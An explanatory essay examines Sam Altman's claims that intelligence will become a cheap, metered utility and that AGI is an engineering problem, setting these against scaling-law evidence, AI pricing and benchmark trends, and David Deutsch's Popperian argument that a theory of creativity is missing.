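# Whether intelligence will become a cheap commodity, and whether AI progress needs new science or only engineering

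## What the two claims say

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do most of the intellectual tasks people can do, including learning new ones. Definitions vary, but OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines it in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Notes from the Circus essay *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* says that OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft reportedly counted AGI as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could earn about $100 billion in profits.

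Some people who build and sell AI make two claims about its future. The commodity claim is that intelligence will become a cheap utility, like electricity. The engineering claim is that developers already know how to build AGI, so building it will mostly take money and effort. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made both. The physicist David Deutsch objects on philosophical grounds that nobody has a theory of how minds create new explanations, and that more computing power will not supply one. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who has since left, objects on scientific grounds that today's models are far worse than people at applying what they have learned to new situations, and that fixing this will take research.

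### How developers train, run and sell a language model

Most of the systems in dispute are large language models. A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. These probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which the model acquires through training.

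In the first stage, a program feeds the model text from web pages, books and computer code. At each point it compares the model's probabilities with the token that follows. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. In the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2 has an error of about 1.6, and one that gave it 0.9 has an error of about 0.1. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Over trillions of tokens, the model comes to predict well, which requires grammar, many facts and some reasoning. Nobody has to label the text by hand, so researchers often call this stage unsupervised learning.

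Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The model writes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure marks each one, and the training program changes the parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more probable. In mathematics the score can come from checking the final answer, in programming from running the code, and in conversation from a second model trained on people's preferences. Because the method depends on having a score, it is much harder to apply where nobody can tell quickly whether an attempt has succeeded, as with a new scientific theory. OpenAI had this sequence in mind from its earliest days. In a 2024 interview for *How To Build The Future*, a series by the start-up investor Y Combinator, Altman recalled a flip chart with the plan to "do a big unsupervised model and then solve RL".

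Inference means running a trained model to get answers. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many current models write out lengthy working before they answer, which often improves the answer but always uses more computing power. The developer pays a large amount once to train each model, while every reply adds an inference cost.

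Customers who build on these models pay per token, at a lower rate for the text they send (input) than for the text they receive (output). Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same month, has the same prices, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 and $10 (Hardwareluxx, *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*). Condensing a 30,000-word document to 1,500 words takes about 40,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, which on Fable 5.2 cost 32 cents and 8 cents. If the model first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, which sellers usually bill as output, the total rises from 40 cents to $1.20.

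The price of a token is therefore a poor guide to the price of a job. OpenAI claims that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, at about 5% of Fable's estimated cost per task, although the two models charge the same per token. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports this claim and gives two reasons for caution: OpenAI ran Fable at its maximum setting and Astra at "xhigh", and Fable's score covers only 113 of the 122 tasks. The real gap may well be smaller, but a token is clearly not a standard amount of useful work in the way that a kilowatt-hour is a standard amount of energy.

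### The commodity claim

The blog post *Three Observations* (Altman, 2025) gives the fullest short statement of the economics. Its first observation is that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", chiefly computing power and data. Each equal step up in intelligence therefore multiplies the resources needed by the same factor. If one step takes ten times the resources, two steps take a hundred times and three take a thousand.

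The second observation is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. Altman compares this with Moore's law, which he puts at a doubling every 18 months. A tenfold yearly fall compounds to about 32-fold over 18 months.

Altman's third observation, that the economic and social value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", gives investors a reason to accept the rising costs implied by his first. Suppose each step of intelligence costs ten times as much as the last. If value also rose tenfold per step, it would only keep pace with cost, but if it rises faster than any fixed multiple, each further step eventually returns more per dollar than the one before. Altman therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

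Altman gives one comparison as evidence for the falling cost: the price per token dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. At tenfold a year, it would have dropped only twenty- to thirtyfold over that period. The comparison also uses two different models, whereas the rule is about a fixed level of ability. Testing the rule would require the fixed-ability price, the lowest price at which a buyer can get a stated level of performance. Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says*, reported that Altman went further at a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, saying that OpenAI had cut the cost of "each unit of intelligence" by more than a factor of ten in each of the last five years. Compounded, that is a fall of more than 100,000-fold.

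Intelligence may not have units. Notes from the Circus objects that "linearly increasing intelligence" means something only on a scale where equal steps represent equal amounts of intelligence, and that nobody has shown such a scale exists. This is a serious problem for the first and third observations, but it barely affects the second, which one can restate as the price of a given score on a given test, without a general measure of intelligence.

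In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman expects the cost of intelligence to eventually "converge to near the cost of electricity" if the production of data centres becomes automated. He puts the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, which would cost about three thousandths of a cent at ten US cents per kilowatt-hour. He also borrows the phrase "too cheap to meter", which an American official applied to electricity in 1954, and calls intelligence that cheap a goal "well within grasp".

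Altman returned to the idea of metering in March 2026, at an infrastructure summit held by the investment company BlackRock. He foresaw intelligence as a utility like electricity or water, which people would "buy from us on a meter". Tech Newsday's *AI could be sold like electricity on a usage meter* (2026) gives a slightly longer version of the remark. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* reports that in the same appearance he repeated the hope of making intelligence too cheap to meter, and granted that the old phrase "didn't quite work" for energy. Taken literally, the two hopes conflict, because a good that is too cheap to meter would not be sold on a meter. He most likely meant that the price per unit would be very low and that bills would grow with use.

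Altman's version of the claim also depends on supply. According to Tech Newsday, he warned at the summit that access could become constrained, or prices could rise significantly, if companies fail to build enough computing capacity. Seven months later, in an October 2026 interview for the podcast Cheeky Pint, he spoke of a "very supply-constrained environment" while discussing memory chips. Windows Central's *You don't hate him enough*, a hostile opinion piece, quotes the passage.

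Being cheap and being a commodity are different things. A commodity is a good sold in standard units that are interchangeable between suppliers, so buyers choose on price. Gold is a commodity, but it is expensive. Conversely, AI could become very cheap while customers still choose suppliers for quality, trust or habit.

### The engineering claim

In November 2024 several outlets reported that Altman had called AGI an engineering problem. Tom's Guide's *Sam Altman claims AGI is coming in 2025* reported that he called it "simply an engineering problem" and the path to it "basically clear". Robb (2024), in *Sam Altman AGI Prediction Boldly Claims Machines Will Think Like Us*, used the phrase "purely an engineering problem". Both articles traced the view to the Y Combinator interview, but an unofficial transcript of it contains neither "engineering problem" nor "basically clear".

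The press paraphrase conveys his general view but omits the reservations in the Y Combinator transcript. He said there that for the first time he felt "we actually know what to do", and he called OpenAI's research path "fairly clear". But he also said that getting to AGI "will still take a huge amount of work" and that there are "some known unknowns". Earlier in the conversation, he acknowledged that the company might hit an unexpected obstacle or be missing something.

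OpenAI sorts AI progress into five levels: chatbots, reasoners, agents that carry out longer tasks, innovators that can investigate something poorly understood, and systems that do the work of a whole organisation. In the interview, Altman said he had expected the step from agents to innovators to need "some medium sized or larger new ideas", but a few demonstrations had changed his mind. In one, at a programming event, a start-up used OpenAI's o1 model to improve an aerofoil over repeated attempts until it produced a competitive amount of lift. He now thought that creative use of existing models could produce a lot of innovation. His judgement is informed, but a few demonstrations are weak evidence for it.

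Altman's later statements are firmer. Al-Sibai's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Figured Out How to Build AGI* quotes a blog post in which he wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI" as it had traditionally understood the term. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman describes the scientific insights behind systems such as GPT-4 and o3 as "hard-won" and says they "will take us very far". He also expects further insights, including better algorithms, and expects AI tools to help find them. He therefore leaves room for more science, but denies that progress has to wait for a discovery nobody yet knows how to make.

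Engineering and open science differ here in how predictably money and effort bring progress. An engineering problem is one whose method people already know, so a city that wants a second tunnel under its river can get a roughly accurate price and completion date. Open science is work on questions whose answer and method are both unknown ("open" here does not refer to open publication). If a government spent ten times as much on finding out what dark matter consists of, no physicist could tell it how much sooner the answer would come.

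Altman's statement that best fits the test is in *Three Observations*, where he writes that developers can apparently spend arbitrary amounts of money and get "continuous and predictable gains". He bases this on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and computing power. This error is usually the one in the Paris example, and a predictable fall in it does not establish predictable progress toward AGI. A system might get steadily better at predicting text and at many useful tasks and still not learn an unfamiliar trade as an apprentice does. The test therefore works only for a stated goal, and the same research programme can pass it for one goal but not another.

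The answer can also change over time. Altman told Y Combinator that OpenAI began with robots and game-playing agents, and that he "had no idea that language models were gonna be the thing". In 2016, more money would have funded more of those projects, but no one could have known which would lead anywhere, and the engineering claim is that this is no longer the case.

### Three separate questions

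People who argue over whether intelligence will be cheap often have different things in mind. There are three questions here:

- Will today's abilities become cheap?
- Will the best ability available at any given time be cheap?
- Will known methods lead to general ability?

AI can be cheap for routine work even when the best model is expensive. An accountancy firm, for example, might use AI to prepare ordinary tax returns at a dollar each and pay far more for the best model on the market to work on international tax disputes.

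Suppose that in ten years a return costs a cent, but handling a dispute with the best model still costs thousands of dollars because the model runs for days on scarce chips. Suppose also that no system can learn a wholly new profession. Then the answer is yes only to the first question.

Suppose instead that known methods have produced a system that can learn any profession, but demand for it has outrun the supply of chips and power. Suppliers can sell every hour of computing at a high price, so an ordinary return still costs a dollar. In this case, the answer is yes only to the third question.

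It is harder to construct a case where only the second question gets a yes, because a cheap best model that could do everything today's models do would make those abilities cheap too. The best model would have to lack some present ability. For example, it might handle disputes for pennies, but its maker, afraid of lawsuits, might block it from preparing returns, so the firm would have to keep paying an older service a dollar for each one. General ability would still be out of reach. This case is far-fetched, and in practice a yes to the second question will nearly always bring a yes to the first, but not the other way around.

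The prices of November 2026 are evidence on the first two questions but not the third. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Sol outscored GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of two months earlier, on the company's own test of everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost. If that is right, a level of ability that had recently been the company's best became much cheaper within months, which is evidence on the first question. Because Astra and Fable are among the best models on sale, the 20% cuts to their token prices are evidence on the second question, but only weak evidence, since the bill also depends on how many tokens a job takes.

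Altman's first observation also makes the second question harder for him to answer than the first. If each step up in intelligence multiplies the resources needed by a fixed amount, the newest step is always the most expensive, and its developer has to recover that cost. Cheaper chips and better methods may offset this. The tenfold yearly fall in cost that Altman describes does not settle whether they will, because it applies to a level of ability that someone has already reached.

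## The argument from scaling: more computing power, better models

People who think that known methods will lead to general ability argue mainly from scaling. AI systems have improved for decades as their developers used more computing power, or "compute", and since 2020 researchers have had formulas for how much a language model improves with more compute. The argument is that if this improvement continues for long enough, it will add up to general intelligence. There is much stronger evidence that the improvement will continue than that it will lead to general intelligence.

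### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known historical version of this argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that general methods which can use ever more computation beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. In his account, researchers keep building their own understanding into their programs, which helps at first, but then progress levels off and a method with less built-in knowledge and far more computation overtakes theirs. Sutton attributes this to the falling cost of computing. Hardware hardly changes within one research project, so adding knowledge seems the only way forward, but much more computation becomes available soon afterwards.

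He gives four main cases. In 1997 a program that relied on massive, deep search beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, programs succeeded at Go through large-scale search and learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models outperformed programs with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other features chosen by hand.

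Sutton's lesson is about which kind of method wins, and it doesn't imply that researchers already have all the methods they need. In his own examples, researchers also had to find ways to use the extra computation, such as self-play in Go or convolution in vision. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, adds that brute-force search fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess. Programs succeed by searching more efficiently, for example by estimating how good a position is instead of playing every line to its end.

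It is also unclear whether language models fit Sutton's advice. They use a general learning method and enormous amounts of computation, as he recommends. But he also wants systems that can discover things as people do, rather than contain what people have discovered, and language models learn largely from text that people wrote.

### The scaling law

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's error falls smoothly as its developers add parameters, data or compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted this formula to the results:

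L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, on the same logarithmic scale as in the Paris example. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure which word follows "My favourite colour is". A/N^a is the extra error from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the extra error from having limited training data. The last two terms together are the removable error.

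Hoffmann and colleagues modeled a language model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, as E + A/N^a + B/D^b, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. They estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a larger model only by using less data. For a tenfold increase in computation, Kaplan's team had recommended 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann's team found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2.

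They tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher. The table shows the errors the formula gives for both models and for a model trained with 100 times Chinchilla's compute.

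| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Error from limited size | Error from limited data | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| 100 times Chinchilla's compute | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 |

With 100 times Chinchilla's compute, a developer can train a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the tokens. The size term then shrinks by a factor of 10^0.34, or about 2.2, and the data term by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. Together, these changes roughly halve the removable error, from 0.247 to 0.124. The geometric mean of the probabilities Chinchilla assigns to the correct token is about 14.4%. It would be 16.3% for the larger model and 18.5% for a perfect predictor.

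The fitted constants were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 data points from one of the published charts and refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of Hoffmann's lead authors confirmed, and the original paper had also rounded its constants too coarsely. Its margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The new estimates are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366.

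With these constants, 100 times the compute leaves about 44% of the removable error instead of about half. But because the floor is higher, Chinchilla has less removable error to begin with (about 0.16), so total error falls by only about 0.09 instead of 0.12. The two estimates of the floor differ by 0.13, about as much as the original formula predicts error will fall with 100 times the compute. It is well established that error falls as compute grows, but nobody knows precisely how far it can fall.

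The advice on how to split a budget still held after the correction. The refitted formula recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann's team had used for Chinchilla, whereas their published formula implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that one ratio works at nearly every budget because the exponents a and b are almost equal, so the size term and the data term shrink at almost the same rate.

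*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that this ratio is best only for minimising training error on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects millions of users may prefer a smaller model trained on more data, because it costs less to run.

### Predictable progress at a rising price

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the same curves to argue that scaling is both impressive and very inefficient, and calls it "poor but predictable scaling". Kaplan's results imply that halving a model's total error takes about a million times as much compute. Ord defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the error, so the compute needed grows as the 20th power of the accuracy (2^20 is about a million). Computer scientists rarely consider a problem with such a large exponent tractable.

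Ord's figure of a million is the increase in compute needed to halve the whole error, which is possible under Kaplan's formula for compute because it has no floor. In Hoffmann's formula the error can never fall below E, so the 100-fold increase in the worked example halves only the part above E. Ord also points out that Hoffmann's curve bends, so the compute needed rises even faster than a fixed power. A floor alone would produce such a bend, because the total error flattens out as it approaches E.

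Under either version, large reductions in error require far more compute. With Hoffmann's original exponents, removing 90% of the removable error would take about three million times as much compute. Altman's claim that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources fits this curve if each halving of the removable error counts as an equal step in intelligence.

Small changes in error can correspond to large changes in what a model can do. Ord estimates that GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. By Hoffmann's formula, a 70-fold increase cuts the removable error by slightly less than half, yet users saw an obvious improvement each time. Some of the improvement in GPT-4 came from better methods and further training, so the comparison is only approximate. Sutskever doubts that another hundredfold increase in compute would transform what models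 can do.

Ord's paradox is compatible with the engineering claim. If spending more reduces error by a known amount, then reducing error is an engineering problem, even if the price is very high. The paradox is a more serious problem for anyone who expects the best available AI capabilities to be cheap.

Developers may still be right to pay for larger training runs. According to Ord, early believers in scaling saw that a big company could afford runs thousands of times larger than any before, and that a system able to replace much of human labour would be worth the cost. Profits may also grow much faster than test scores, a version of Altman's third observation. And a sufficiently capable system might find better methods itself.

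Ord also concludes that much more efficient ways of learning must be possible, since people become generally intelligent without reading an internet's worth of text. This conclusion favours new science. If someone found such a method, the industry could run it in its existing data centres. Hoffmann and colleagues similarly urge researchers to look for methods with larger exponents. Most efficiency gains reduce the computing needed for each improvement by a constant factor, whereas a larger exponent would make models improve faster as computing power grows.

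### Effective compute

How fast developers move along the curve depends on their algorithms as well as the number of chips they buy. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency, which are reductions in the compute needed to reach a given performance. A method that halves the compute needed doubles the effective compute of a developer's existing chips.

In a June 2026 report, since revised, Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth rates: 1.5-fold for compute per dollar, 2.5-fold for investment in hardware, and 3-fold for the efficiency of algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. By Hoffmann's original formula, tenfold yearly growth would halve the removable error about every two years.

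The hardware figure is the most reliable, since it rests on about six decades of data. The investment figure describes only the past decade and depends on what investors will pay. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of findings from a research organisation that tracks AI, shows spending on compute recently growing faster than this, at 4 times a year for Anthropic and 3 times for OpenAI. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. Growth of this kind has to slow eventually, since even at 2.5-fold a year that bill would reach almost $4 trillion a year after five years.

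Estimates of the algorithmic figure vary widely, and Genewein and colleagues cite one of about 6 a year for recent models. Using 6 instead of 3 doubles the product to 22.5, while keeping 3 and holding investment flat cuts it to 4.5. After five years, effective compute would have grown about 5.8 million-fold in the high case, 180,000-fold in the central case and 1,800-fold in the low case. Even in the low case, the removable error would halve about every three years if the algorithmic gains also hold for larger models.

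The price of today's abilities depends much less on the investment figure. Genewein and colleagues expect better hardware and algorithms to cut the compute cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year, even if investment stops growing. At a fourfold yearly drop, a job that needs $1 billion of compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. This is a projection from past rates, but it doesn't depend on models becoming more capable.

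### From lower error to general ability

The error is an average over all kinds of text. Even if it keeps falling as the formula predicts, the formula does not show which abilities a model will have at a given error. Some abilities have seemed to "emerge" suddenly, with small models failing completely at a task and larger ones succeeding.

Genewein and colleagues cite research suggesting that at least some of these jumps come from the way researchers score the task, because a steady improvement in skill can produce a sudden rise in the score. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, the model gets each digit right with the same independent probability, and only a fully correct answer counts. At 50% per digit, the model gets about 0.1% of sums right. At 80% it gets 11% right, and at 95% it gets 60%.

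This makes emergence less mysterious but only partly helps with forecasting. Someone who knew the probability per digit could predict the score, but for a task like running a research project, nobody knows what all the steps are or how reliable a model must be at each one. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists two other complications. In inverse scaling, larger models do worse at a task than smaller ones. In grokking, a model memorises its training examples and becomes able to solve new ones only after much more training.

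The formula also assumes enough data. Hoffmann and colleagues had more text than they needed, and they state that their results should hold for other datasets as long as training makes no more than one pass through the data. The worked example needs 14 trillion tokens, and another hundredfold increase in compute would raise that to 140 trillion. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Training on model-generated text can make today's systems worse, but the researchers think simulations and interactive environments might supply good data.

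The best model size for a given computing budget may also depend on the kind of data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) compares two of the Hoffmann team's estimates for a model with Gopher's budget. The estimated best size was 40 billion parameters with one dataset and fitting method, and 73 billion with another. A developer who moves from web text to simulated experiments may therefore have to fit a new scaling curve.

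Genewein and colleagues take scaling seriously but do not think current methods are sufficient. They report a fairly broad consensus that large-scale training on human data, followed by fine-tuning and longer thinking, will not reach human-level AGI. The missing abilities they name include continual learning (learning while in use), much larger working memory and robust decision-making in interactive settings. They describe work on these as an evolution of current methods because a large research community is already pursuing it. That community may well succeed, but identifying the missing abilities does not mean researchers know how to build them.

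### Reasoning models and Epoch's index

Defenders of scaling can reply that they never planned to rely on text prediction alone. Developers now also scale reinforcement learning and the time a model spends thinking before it answers. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training have begun to use as much compute as the initial stage, or more. Hoffmann's formula therefore describes a shrinking share of what developers do.

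OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, showed that both methods work. Its accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, rose steadily as OpenAI increased the compute for either reinforcement learning or thinking. Both charts show compute on a logarithmic scale, so equal gains again required multiplying the compute. About 100 times as much compute for thinking raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%. The line for reinforcement learning was about half as steep, so the same gain would take about 10,000 times as much compute.

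Known methods may produce an ability that remains expensive to use, because longer thinking raises the cost of every answer. Reinforcement learning also depends on scoring, so success in competition mathematics is weak evidence that models will do well at work that is hard to score.

Broader evidence comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, called benchmarks, into one score per model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the index uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. A computer program estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. The basic relation is an S-shaped curve:

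expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

Here c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Harder benchmarks can therefore be used to measure progress as models approach perfect scores on easier ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the underlying method, which uses no information about dates or compute and so does not assume that the index rises steadily.

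Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. GPT-4 scored 126.2 at its release in March 2023. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026 and still had the highest score in early August. The 90% interval for its score, 159.3 to 165.8, spans about half a year of progress at the recent pace, so the long trend is much better evidence than the order of any two neighbouring models.

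Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration starting in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning and reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that progress did not stall once larger training runs gave diminishing returns, but weaker evidence that scale alone is enough, since the pace increased when developers changed the method. People who think AI progress needs only engineering can answer that reinforcement learning was on OpenAI's flip chart from the beginning.

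Returns on compute can also look poor on one measure but not on another. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When Epoch launched its index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, a steady gain of 14 points a year means time horizons grow exponentially, by about sevenfold a year, which is faster than Anthropic's or OpenAI's spending on compute.

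Neither measure shows what the progress is worth. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, one participant considers the assumption that a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much. Doubling the time horizon would then never justify more than doubling the cost. The participant finds this too simple and asks whether anyone has evidence on how a model's value changes with its abilities, and Ord's paradox depends largely on the answer.

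The index is an imperfect measure of general ability. Epoch warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and that a model's score may shift when Epoch adds new results. Epoch also changed its statistical method in November 2026, so older values may not match newer ones exactly. Abilities without a good benchmark, such as learning a job over several months, do not affect the score.

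A single number also hides differences between people and models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* reports that most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single scale can reproduce both orderings, so the post uses four. In November 2026, Epoch gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models tasks from its own staff's work. None of the six met its standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its index.

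## The philosophical argument that a theory of creativity is missing

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, rejects the claim that AI progress needs only engineering. He argues that people are generally intelligent because they can create new explanations, that no program can do this, and that nobody will write one that can until someone works out how people do it. His argument does not depend on how fast test scores rise. He made it in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and in "Creative Blocks", a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon. In an abridged version of the essay from the Oxford Martin School (2012), he calls the whole problem of developing AGI "a matter of philosophy, not computer science or neurophysiology".

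### The argument step by step

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Physics permits artificial minds, because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical object, including a brain.
2. Knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and criticise their guesses. They do not extract explanations from data.
3. Nobody knows how people create these guesses.
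4. Nobody can write a program for an ability that nobody understands.
5. Therefore a philosophical advance, a theory of how minds create explanations, must come before an AGI program.

The first premise separates Deutsch from people who think AGI is impossible. It rests on the universality of computation, the principle that one kind of machine can run every program that any other computer can. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) doubts that this principle covers everything. It argues that no list of arrangements of atoms defines "vehicle" or "game", because purposes and meanings belong to another level of description. But a program that reproduced everything a brain's atoms do would use the word "game" as that brain does, even if no one could define games in terms of atoms. The premise is probably true, though it shows only that a suitable program exists, not that anyone could afford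 to run it.

Most replies to Deutsch address the fourth premise. His rule of thumb is that if you can't program something, you haven't understood it. The argument needs the converse, that if you haven't understood something, you can't program it, which doesn't follow from the rule.

### Popper on induction

Deutsch takes his theory of knowledge from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science works without induction. Induction means inferring a general rule from repeated cases, such as concluding that all swans are white after seeing only white ones. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that past cases, however many, prove nothing about the next one. Popper agreed, and concluded that scientists instead start from a problem, guess at a solution and try to refute it. A single black swan, for example, would refute the rule that all swans are white.

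Popper also denied that people get their ideas by induction, and Deutsch's argument depends on this claim. Any set of data fits many rules. The sequence 2, 4, 8 fits "double each time", which makes the next number 16, but it also fits n² − n + 2, which makes it 14. Neither rule is in the numbers, so somebody has to think of it. *The Case for a Critical Rationalist Approach to AGI*, a defence of Popper's school, concludes that induction is impossible and so cannot be how people create knowledge.

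In "Creative Blocks", Deutsch recalls seeing thousands of dates that all began with 19, yet not being surprised when they began with 20, because he understood how calendars work. A statistician could answer that only a very crude method would have predicted 19 forever, and that a program with a century of dates and some arithmetic would also have predicted 2000. This is a fair answer to the example, but Deutsch can still ask where the program's hypothesis that years count upward came from.

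Deutsch (2019) makes the same complaint about Bayesian updating, a rule for revising the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence comes in. He writes in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that it can only fine-tune existing guesses or choose among them. Suppose an astronomer in 1900 had divided all her confidence among versions of Newton's theory of gravity. Updating on the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit might have shifted her confidence from one version to another, but not to general relativity, which Einstein had not yet thought of.

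Popper's account has a well-known weakness. Engineers trust a theory because it has passed tests, and critics such as the philosopher Wesley Salmon argued that this trust is itself inductive. The objection matters less for AGI, because Deutsch's argument needs only the weaker claim that explanations do not come from the data themselves.

### Why Deutsch distrusts tests of behaviour

A programmer normally specifies what a program should output and then tests whether it does. In "Creative Blocks", Deutsch imagines commissioning a program to explain dark matter. If the specification listed the acceptable explanations, none of them would be new, because its writer would already have created them. The specification could instead require the explanation to correctly predict how galaxies rotate. Its writer would then not need to have an explanation already, but a formula could pass this test without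 explaining anything.

Deutsch also rejects the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a program from a person by conversation. He sees no reason to think that a program that keeps the judge unsure for longer is closer to being a person. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also decide not to play, or invent a different game. In his view, a general intelligence chooses its own problems. He compares testing for this to a school exam in disobedience.

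Deutsch's standard for AGI is stricter than OpenAI's economic definition, which doesn't require a system to choose what to work on. A system could therefore do most of the world's office work cheaply and still not be what he means by AGI. He also regards any AGI as a person, and in the Oxford Martin School version of his essay he says that treating one like an ordinary program would be slavery. His view would therefore rule out selling AGI as a metered service.

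Other philosophers and scientists think behaviour is the right standard. A commentary in *Nature* argues that AGI has already arrived, because language models show enough breadth and depth of ability to meet the standard people apply to each other. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, calls this argument circular, since engineers build the models to produce the signs that the tests look for. That is a good reason to distrust any single test. But people also have to judge one another's intelligence from what they say and do. Deutsch himself expects that we will know an AGI when we see one, though he rejects a fixed test that developers could train a program to pass.

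### The exchange over quantum gravity

Altman asked Deutsch about this on 24 September 2025. According to TelecomLive's *Would that be enough to convince you*, Altman was in Berlin to collect an award from the publisher Axel Springer. Mathias Döpfner, interviewing him on stage, asked about his favourite book, Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, and then surprised him by bringing in Deutsch live from Oxford.

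Altman asked Deutsch to suppose that a future model, GPT-8, had solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling gravity with quantum theory. The model could tell the story of how it had done this and why it had decided to work on the problem, but it "still just looked like a language model output", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if...*. Altman asked whether that would convince him, and Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

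Deutsch conceded that something that looks like a language model could be an AGI, and that its output could persuade him of it. He did not concede that current models are close, or that more training would get them there. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", rather than turning prompts into output. A model that solved quantum gravity because a physicist told it to would not meet his condition. Researchers would also have to check the model's story about its motives, because a language model can write a plausible one whether or not it is true.

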